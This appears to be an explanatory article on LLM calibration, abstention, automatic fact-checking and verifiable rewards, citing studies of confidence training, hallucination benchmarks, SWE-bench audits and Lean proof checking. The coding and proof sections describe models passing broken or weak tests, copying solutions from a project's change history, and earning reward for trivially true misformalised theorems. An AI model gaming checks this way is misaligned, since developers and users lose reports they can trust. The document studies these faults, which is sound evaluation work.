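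The effect on a single answer can still be substantial. One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud). The model rewarded only for correctness named the wrong scientist with 100% confidence. The model with the confidence reward also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence and a comment that the person was not well known in the field. The lower confidence helps only if the reader sees it or it triggers an abstention.

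OLMo-2-7B gave results much like Qwen2.5's, with a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 elsewhere. The newer Qwen3-8B had a higher error on HotpotQA (0.23) than elsewhere (0.17), mainly because the training had improved its calibration on HotpotQA less. Calibration error depends on the difficulty of each test and the model's initial confidence, as well as the distance from the training domain.

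Training on a narrow subject can also affect the answers themselves. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues gave one version of the mathematics model examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty. This reduced the calibration error outside mathematics to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 44%, from 51% without the examples. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to give numbers for questions unrelated to mathematics raised its accuracy to 50%.

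### Confidence levels the model never tries

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason why confidence rewards achieve less than the derivation suggests. Before any confidence training, three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

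The mathematics is simple if the model chooses from a fixed list of confidence levels. Let πᵢ be the probability that it chooses level i, uᵢ the expected reward for that level and J its average reward over all levels. The training then changes the model's preference for level i in proportion to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence on 99 tries out of 100 and 30% on the other. The expected squared error is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.63 for stating 95%, so stating 30% is clearly better. But the push from training towards 30% is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model already stated 30% on a fifth of its tries, the push would be about 16 times as strong.

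A model can be overconfident even on questions from the subject it trained on, if they are harder than most of its training questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using Damani and colleagues' reward, then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the share of replies that were right and that reply's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for a right reply and 20% for a wrong one, so the average target across all 50 is still 40%. Wang and colleagues then select equal numbers of examples for each target and train the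 model to state those confidences, but to imitate the reasoning only in the replies that were right.

The training questions were mathematical, and the tests were eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, most of them factual. "Separation" in the table is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. All the figures are averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other tests | Brier score, other tests | Separation, mathematics | Separation, other tests |
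|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 72% | 66% |
| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 73% | 64% |
| Correctness and confidence | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 82% | 69% |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and confidence | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 86% | 71% |

The CalibSFT results are some of the best evidence for transfer. CalibSFT used only mathematics, yet it removed about two fifths of the calibration error that remained on the other tests. Wang and colleagues also combined it with four other confidence rewards, and the error on the other tests fell each time, to between 0.17 and 0.19.

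The Brier scores are less impressive. A model that always states 50% confidence scores exactly 0.25, whatever the questions. Outside mathematics, all five methods scored worse than this without CalibSFT, from just over 0.25 to 0.46, and only slightly better than this with it, between 0.22 and 0.24.

Compared with no training, CalibSFT followed by the confidence reward raised separation by 14 points in mathematics but by less than six on the other tests. Outside mathematics, calibration therefore seems to have improved mostly because the model stated lower confidence in general, rather than because it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lower confidence helps when a model is overconfident, but it would make calibration worse on an easy test, and it doesn't help much in deciding which questions to decline.

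Two other papers support this. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after confidence training, models mostly state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong. It proposes reading confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens instead of having the model write a number. *CALIBER* (2026) tests another training method and reports better calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, but describes calibration outside the training domain as still challenging. It also tests the method on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, too few for a precise comparison.

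### Questions that have no answer

Confidence training teaches a model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model also has to recognise questions that nobody could answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning can remove that ability. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Three of the trained models refused fewer than 10% of the unanswerable questions in each of three test sets, and the fourth refused at most 16% in any set.

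They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by removing a necessary fact from a real problem, making a condition vague or contradictory, or deleting the question itself. Every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model being trained didn't know the answer. That model earned a point for solving an answerable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise.

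The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused. The factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of questions such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Mathematics (UMWP): ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
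| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The three larger models carried the habit of refusing over from mathematics to factual questions almost completely, a much stronger result than in any of the confidence experiments. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse even in mathematics. The larger models lost a little accuracy on answerable mathematics, usually zero to five percentage points, and up to eight on a set of 40 competition problems. Some of this loss may come from faulty training data, since about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered in a checked sample were not properly unanswerable.

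However, all five sets of answerable questions in the experiment were mathematical, so a model could score well on SelfAware by refusing too much, as it could on the tests that use invented names.

The reward teaches a model to notice that a problem lacks a necessary fact, but not to decline a complete question because it has forgotten the answer. Suppose a model estimates a probability u that a question is unanswerable and a probability c that its answer would be right if the question is answerable. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u) × c. If the question is clearly answerable, u is close to zero and even a poor guess earns more on average than a refusal. With u at 1% and c at 20%, answering earns about 0.20 and refusing earns 0.01. HalluHard's questions about obscure papers require a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

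Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, as evidence beyond this experiment that language models have trouble abstaining when they should and that training them to reason often makes this worse.

### Clinical questions without the right option

Commercial models have a similar problem on a medical test. For *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as correct and choosing any of the other three as a hallucination.

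| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose another option | Chose another option with high confidence (about 80% or more) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 62% | 43% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 63% | 42% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 76% | 76% | over 99% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% | 19% | 69% |

(The paper also tested Llama 3, but the rates it reports for that model don't add up to 100%.)

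GPT-5 had been well calibrated on the original questions. It answered 83% of them correctly, with an average stated confidence of 81% and a calibration error of 0.04. When the correct option was removed, it chose a wrong option instead of "insufficient information" in 81% of cases. Random guessing would have done so in 75%.

GPT-5's average confidence, however, fell from 81% to 69%, and only about a quarter of its wrong choices had high confidence, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 was still badly overconfident by the paper's scoring, but it detected that something was wrong with the question more often than its choices suggest. Tahermazandarani and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues for the idea that larger models may be better at assessing their own knowledge. These results suggest that stating lower confidence and choosing to abstain should be measured separately,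 because a model can get better at one and worse at the other.

The multiple-choice format itself discourages abstention. Ordinary exam questions always include a right option, and accuracy scoring gives a wrong answer the same zero as an abstention. A model trained on thousands of such questions is likely to guess on new ones too. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and list the fixed format among the study's limitations.

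The replacement option, "Insufficient information", also misdescribes what is wrong with the question. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and offers vitamins A, D and K. The question contains enough information to answer it, but the correct answer, vitamin C, isn't listed. "Insufficient information" is false, and the accurate choice, "none of these", isn't available. The more facts a model has learned, the more often it will face this problem. The 81% therefore shows that GPT-5 tends to pick from the options it is given, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5 would invent a diagnosis for a patient whose test results were missing. Asking the same questions without options, and removing clinical facts instead of answers, would test that more directly.

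In another part of the study, the researchers kept the options the same and added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. All the clinical details were still there, and the models' accuracy and confidence hardly changed. The paper treats the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But with the strongest warning, GPT-5 was right 84% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80%, so lowering its confidence would have made it less well calibrated.

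### Whether varied training would help

Together, the experiments support partial transfer. Confidence training on one subject usually improves a model's calibration on others, but the model is often still not much better calibrated than one that always states 50%. Refusals can transfer much more strongly, at least for questions that are visibly incomplete or unanswerable.

Damani and colleagues believe that a more diverse training set would improve calibration on new subjects, but they didn't test this. Shi and colleagues provide some support for the idea, since adding one new kind of question to a tenth of the training set changed the models' behaviour well beyond mathematics. But a lack of variety in the training questions is not the only obstacle. Wang and colleagues roughly halved the error outside mathematics for some methods by giving the model practice at stating a wider range of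 confidences, without adding questions from any other subject.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same number of questions, drawn from one, four or sixteen subjects, and compare them on a subject none of them had seen. The sets would need to be equally difficult, because Damani and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' results show that a change in difficulty alone can worsen calibration. None of these three experiments made that comparison. Even if training on more subjects helped, the example of the paintings suggests a limit. A model learns to distrust a familiar name only if its training includes questions where familiarity misleads, and a developer can't list in advance every kind of question where that happens.

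A developer who knows the new domain can correct some of the error with a small graded sample. If the model assigns 70% confidence to its answers to 100 questions about paintings and 20 are right, its true accuracy at that confidence is probably between 12% and 28%, and the developer can lower the confidence figure to match. This corrects the average confidence but doesn't improve the separation between right and wrong answers, which was only about 70% outside mathematics even for the best-trained models. Someone also has to grade a new sample for each domain.

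## Automatic fact-checkers for long answers

Grading a new sample by hand for every subject is slow, especially when the answers are long. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short biographies written by chatbots. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 separate facts and cost about $4 each to check. An automatic fact-checker does this work with a language model and usually a search engine. It splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it.

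### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an imaginary bridge:

> The Corven Bridge opened in 1931. Anna Keller, who had won the city's engineering prize, designed it. It can carry lorries of up to 20 tonnes unless the river is in flood. It was the county's first steel bridge.

The checker first has a language model split the paragraph into claims that each contain one fact. The result might be:

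1. The Corven Bridge opened in 1931.
2. Anna Keller designed it.
3. Anna Keller had won the city's engineering prize.
4. The bridge can carry lorries of up to 20 tonnes.
5. It was the county's first steel bridge.

In claims 2 and 5, it is no longer clear what "it" refers to. Claim 4 has lost its condition, so a source that mentions the flood rule would contradict it, even though the original sentence was right. *MedScore* (2025) lists vague references and dropped conditions among the faults in how checkers split medical answers. Splitting can also add claims that were not in the answer, or repeat a claim so that it counts twice.

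The usual repair is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, but this can add too much. If claim 2 becomes "Anna Keller, winner of the city's engineering prize, designed the Corven Bridge", a mistake about the prize makes the whole claim fail. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes this problem. *DnDScore* (2024) points out that adding the same context to several claims inflates the score, because the context is verified each time. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the missing detail. "The county" could mean the county as it was in 1931 or as it is now. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), earlier tools either ignore such ambiguity or assume they can always resolve it.

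Next, the checker writes search queries. The query "Corven Bridge opened 1931" may return pages about another bridge of the same name, and including the date favours pages that repeat it, even if it's wrong. The checker then fetches sources, but the page on weight limits may be ten years old, and the engineer's report may exist only as a PDF that the checker can't open.

Finally, a language model judges whether the sources support each claim. If a page says the bridge is made of steel but doesn't mention any other bridges in the county, it only partly supports claim 5. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its checker sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them, and that evidence from the wrong date could affect verdicts on time-sensitive claims.

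### From Wikipedia to full documents

FActScore checks model-written biographies against Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it agrees to write. Min and colleagues chose this setting because it roughly satisfies three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. When people marked the claims, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

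The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but this is the difference between the program's overall score for a model and the human score, not the share of wrong verdicts. Suppose 58 of 100 claims are true, and the program rejects ten true claims and accepts ten false ones. Its score of 58% is correct, although 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. The version that came within 2 points of the human score for ChatGPT was 10 points off for PerplexityAI, and no version stayed within 2 points for all three models tested.

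SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check claims on any subject. For each claim, a language model (GPT-3.5-turbo in the original, according to *HalluLens*, 2025) writes five search queries one at a time, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then judges the claim. But SAFE receives only snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows with each link.

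HalluHard's judge can open web pages. It runs up to five searches per claim, stopping early if it has enough evidence, and typically fetches up to two web pages and one PDF at each step. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini checks the claim against them. Because GPT-5-mini gets only these passages, it could miss a qualification elsewhere in a long document.

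Fan and colleagues give an example where opening the source changed the verdict. A model had cited a review article on leptoquarks, a kind of hypothetical particle, for a claim about how they affect a rare decay. The snippets showed only that the article was about leptoquarks, so SAFE rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge found the relevant discussion in the article and accepted the claim.

The judge treats missing evidence inconsistently. It is instructed to record no hallucination when a website blocks access, but it fails a claim when a search returns too little to confirm the citation. In one legal example, the judge found the right court opinion online but couldn't confirm its volume and page numbers, so it marked a correct citation as wrong.

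### Agreement with human labels

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and check the claims in ten answers to research questions, about 120 in total. This took around ten hours. The table shows how often the humans agreed with each other, and how often three automatic checkers agreed with the humans' consensus.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
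|---|---|---|
| SAFE and humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search and humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge and humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| The two humans | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The humans' 92.5% agreement matches 99 claims out of 107, and the three checkers' figures for support match 81, 84 and 87 correct verdicts out of 99. So the checkers' scores probably cover only the claims on which the humans agreed, which are likely easier. If so, HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by six claims. With 99 claims, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be from 80% to 93%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the claims come from only ten answers.

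Fan and colleagues also asked someone to review the judge's verdicts on 100 legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts on whether a claim was supported, but seeing a verdict first may encourage agreement.

Many of the judge's mistakes were about how closely a source must match a claim. It rejected a claim about a psychology book because the claim's sample questions for physics students weren't in the book, although they reasonably illustrated its advice. It made the opposite mistake with a claim about a trademark case, accepting a general rule about puns that the court had never stated.

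Other comparisons found lower agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed only 69% of the time on whether cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Some claims were hard to understand, and agreement rose to 75% when claims from one particularly confusing system were excluded. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) also reports 69% agreement between humans and VeriScore, a later checker that extracts only verifiable claims. Even this figure may be too high, because the humans relied mainly on the search snippets that VeriScore retrieved.

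Human labels can be wrong too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers already knew whether some of the claims were correct, and four in five of those contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these known claims correctly. They missed between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors, depending on how many of their mistakes were on sound claims.

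The specialists were much more accurate when they reviewed a program's objections to the existing labels and the evidence for each objection, reaching 90.9% after four rounds. Huang and colleagues used this process to build a new benchmark. Their own checker, which reads documents and asks follow-up questions about them, was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on this benchmark. Part of that lead may come from the fact that programs of the same kind proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels.

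### Why most warnings can be false alarms

A checker with 88% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when few claims are false. Suppose 5% of a model's 1,000 claims are false, and the checker is right 88% of the time on both true and false claims.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| True claims | 114 | 836 | 950 |
| Total | 158 | 842 | 1,000 |

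Only 44 of the 158 claims the checker flagged, or 28%, are false, so an editor who deleted everything it flagged would also remove 114 true claims. The checker is still useful for finding fairly safe claims, because under 1% of the claims it passes are false.

The checker's errors also distort comparisons between models. When a model's true hallucination rate is 5%, the checker measures 15.8%. For a second model with a true rate of 1%, it would measure 12.8%, so a fivefold difference would look small. The problem is milder when false claims are more common. If 30% of the claims were false, which is roughly the measured rate of the best configuration on HalluHard, about 76% of the flagged claims would be false.

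If we know how accurate the checker is, we can correct for its mistakes. In this example,

true rate = (measured rate − 12%) / 76%,

which turns 15.8% back into 5%. But suppose the checker was really right on only 85% of the true claims. It would then measure 18.7%, and the formula would give nearly 9% instead of 5%. A test with 99 claims can't distinguish an accuracy of 85% from one of 88%. The two kinds of accuracy also needn't be equal. A lenient judge like the one in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* would give fewer false alarms but miss more false claims.

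Some apparent false alarms are real errors that the human experts missed. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, had fact-checkers review over 200 claims that an AI judge had flagged as false and experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

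### Two definitions of a hallucination

Agreement between checkers and humans also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions using short answers. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the answer key doesn't support. Under the second, it must contradict the key or contain a specific false detail. If the key is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine", this true answer is a hallucination under the first definition.

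They took 300 questions from three common datasets, collected answers from three small models, and had a person label all 900 answers using the second definition. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed on 90%. Seven language models then judged the answers with prompts based on each definition. The table shows results for four of these judges, with percentages calculated from the study's error counts. The first person labelled 45% of the answers as hallucinations.

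| Judge | Hallucination rate: unsupported by the key | Hallucination rate: contradicted or false | Agreement with the person: first definition | Agreement with the person: second definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 44% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 19% | 64% | 68% |

Changing the definition in the prompt nearly halved the hallucination rate that GPT-5.4 measured for the same answers. The rate that Claude Opus 4.7 measured hardly changed, apparently because it didn't apply the first definition strictly. A more capable judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels have the intended meaning. Llama 3 8B missed most of the hallucinations under the second definition.

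The second prompt was also longer and more detailed, so Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to test the effects of the definition and the detail separately. Only the definition made a clear difference. In another experiment, when they removed the extra information from answers, the share of correct answers that the first prompt flagged fell from 53% to 23%.

Researchers use these labels to evaluate hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to predict whether an answer is false. A detector that agreed with the person on all 900 answers would be 57% accurate against GPT-5.4's labels under the first definition and 86% accurate under the second. A worse detector that flagged long answers could score higher under the first definition.

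The answer keys in this study are only a few words long, which makes the first definition unusually harsh. A checker that searches the web can look for support in far more text, although HalluHard's judge also fails a true claim if the cited page doesn't support it.

The choice of judge and evidence also matters for long answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more accurate and found that changing the judge or the source of evidence altered the scores more than any of the training methods did.

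### Questions with no record to check against

Better searching and clearer definitions don't help when no reliable record settles the question.

A chatbot might make a claim about a private fact, such as "Your landlord has already received your letter." No public page would show whether this is true. A checker with access to the landlord's email might find out, but few people would agree to that. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun et al., 2025) lists privacy and incomplete coverage among the drawbacks of checking against outside sources.

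A claim about a future event, such as "The Corven Bridge will reopen in March", may match the council's published schedule, but the schedule shows when the council plans to reopen the bridge, not whether the work will finish on time.

If a paper published yesterday reports that a drug halves the risk of stroke, a checker can confirm that the claim appears in the paper, but it can't confirm the effect until other researchers have tested it. Huang and colleagues note that support from one text is not the same as scientific consensus, since the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Verifying a single difficult claim can take an expert hours.

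**Contested judgements.** *NewsBench* gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts can read the same government statements and disagree about whether they amount to "most". On the benchmark's test claims, expert agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* reports 0.06 on a similar scale for claims about the arts and humanities, although its annotators gave the same verdict 73% of the time. Most of the claims received the same label, so much of that agreement could have come from chance.

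Automatic fact-checkers can fail when their sources are wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said a film had won its director "various" debut awards, while a table in the same article listed only one. A model that repeated the text was wrong even though it had a source. Some sources are deliberately false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studies how misleading documents lead AI research tools to false conclusions, and uses another model to check whether each document's main claim is true. That model relies on its own memory and on other web pages, so it would have trouble catching an error that many sites have copied.

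Checking an answer's claims one by one can't reveal what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues show a short biography of Mary I of England whose facts are nearly all correct. It describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place and became queen. In a medical answer, the missing fact could be a dangerous drug interaction. Some benchmarks try to measure completeness by counting supported claims up to a target number, but 20 trivial facts then score as well as 20 important ones. The counted claims may also be irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points for the training methods that produced long answers.

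One alternative is to check the model against itself. SelfCheckGPT compares repeated answers to the same question, like the consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment, and also misses mistakes that the model repeats. In a legal example from Yang and colleagues, nearly all the repeated answers contained the same error, and SelfCheckGPT gave a hallucination score of only 0.1 out of 1. Their own method, MetaQA, rewords the answer, writes versions that contradict it, and has the model judge each version separately. It gave the same answer a score of 1. On a scale that combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that are right, MetaQA averaged 0.44 for Mistral-7B, against 0.21 for SelfCheckGPT. But both methods would miss an error that the model repeats however the question is worded.

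### The cost of "cannot tell"

A checker that can return "cannot tell" avoids many unjustified verdicts, but someone then has to decide what to do with the unresolved claims.

Automatic fact-checkers can leave many of the claims in a long answer unverified. *LLMpedia* (2026) had a language model write an encyclopedia from memory and checked the claims with a judge that could answer "insufficient evidence". The judge rated 68.4% of the claims true and 30.5% unverifiable, leaving about 1% rated false. The model's accuracy is about 98% if we ignore the unverifiable claims and 68% if we count them as errors. Even if every verdict was right, its real accuracy could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

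"False" is also hard to distinguish from "cannot tell". In a check of 99 verdicts, the *LLMpedia* judge had put 33 claims in each of three categories, but the human experts considered only 24 false. The judge and the experts often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

Suppose the checker in the earlier example now answers "cannot tell" on 200 of the 1,000 claims, including 90 of the 114 true claims and 16 of the 44 false claims it used to flag. It now flags only 52 claims, of which 28 (54%) are false, so its warnings are about twice as reliable as before. But someone has to check the 200 undecided claims by hand, which would take nearly 17 hours at the pace of Fan and colleagues' annotators, about 12 claims an hour. If nobody does, publishing those claims lets through the 16 false ones the checker used to flag, and deleting them removes at least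 90 true ones.

How a benchmark scores claims that the fact-checker cannot verify can also change what developers reward. Leaving these claims out of the score favours a model that replaces checkable statements with vague or obscure ones. If they count as errors, a model is penalised for reporting new findings or giving sensible advice that no published source contains.

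## Tests, proof checkers and rubrics as rewards in training

Developers can avoid unverifiable claims in training by using questions whose answers a program can check. The program can compare a model's answer to a competition problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model writes. Researchers call rewards computed this way verifiable rewards. But tests and proof checkers have gaps. Extending the method to medicine, law or writing also usually means replacing the program with a language model's judgement.

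### From sampled answers to a trained model

As in the confidence experiments, the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the higher-scoring ones. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. A program computes the scores, so nobody has to read the answers and a developer can repeat this millions of times.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times. It gets the answer right twice and wrong five times, and replies "I don't know" once. The table compares a plain pass/fail reward with one that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

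| Reply | Number | Pass/fail reward | Difference from average | Reward with penalty of 1 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

Under pass/fail rewards, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training discourages both equally. Training can never encourage abstaining, because the group's average score can't be below zero. If all eight attempts fail, nothing changes. If one succeeds by luck, abstaining becomes less likely. Even a model that solves only one such problem in a hundred therefore gradually stops saying "I don't know", which fits the loss of refusals that Shi and colleagues measured after ordinary reinforcement learning.

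In principle, the penalty fixes this, since a program can easily distinguish "I don't know" from a wrong number. Finding a program that reliably identifies wrong answers is harder.

### Why mathematics and code came first

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. An engineer may need hours to repair a program that a computer can test in seconds. When answers are easier to check than to find, a model can learn from problems without being given their solutions.

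Much mathematical training checks only the model's final answer, by comparing it with a stored one. This is easy only because somebody has already solved the problem. It also ignores the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

The advantage shrinks for long proofs written in ordinary language. In *Our First Proof submissions*, published in February 2026, OpenAI presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In October the company announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI was withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists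 decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

Testing also can't establish a claim about every case. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Real test suites try only a few inputs. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time.

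### Tests that reject good repairs and accept bad ones

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of coding models, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a problem to fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones.

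SWE-bench Verified still contained many unfair tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults. One task asked for support for Python's type hints in a diagram tool, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name therefore fails immediately.

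The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too weak, because it looked at tasks that a model failed, and a model passes weak tests. Weak tests are arguably worse for training, since they reward bad repairs, while overly strict tests withhold the reward from good ones.

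Strict tests can also teach models the bad habit of supplying details that nobody gave them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. This works when a model recalls the details correctly, but rewarding it would teach a model with less reliable recall to invent them.

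OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it audited that benchmark too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

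This audit found weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers identified them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The real share could be higher than either figure, because the reviewers examined only the flagged tasks.

The pass rate shows that models succeeded on broken tasks. If 30% were broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could have passed at most 70%. The best model passed 80.3%, so it passed at least 10% of the tasks, about 75, despite their being broken. It may have passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others because it had memorised or guessed details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solution from the project's change history.

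An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the description was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. This is lower than OpenAI's figure partly because the audit didn't count weak tests, which make a task easier.

These are benchmarks, and nobody outside the companies can audit the tasks used for training. But a developer who builds training tasks from the same kind of material, and reuses the tests that came with it, should expect similar faults. Training also needs far more tasks than teams of six engineers could review.

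### What a proof checker certifies

Unlike a test, a formal proof can cover every case. People or models write mathematical statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Some true statements have no proof for the kernel to check, but a much more common problem is that the formal statement doesn't match the question.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On a line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its end points.) A faithful translation says that the set contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every other point y. A second version omits the requirement that the set contain any points. This makes it false, because an empty set has no highest point, so no prover can earn a reward for it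 honestly. A third version reverses the order, so that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and a model rewarded for proving it would get full credit for a one-line proof. The paper reports that current translation programs accept all three versions as valid.

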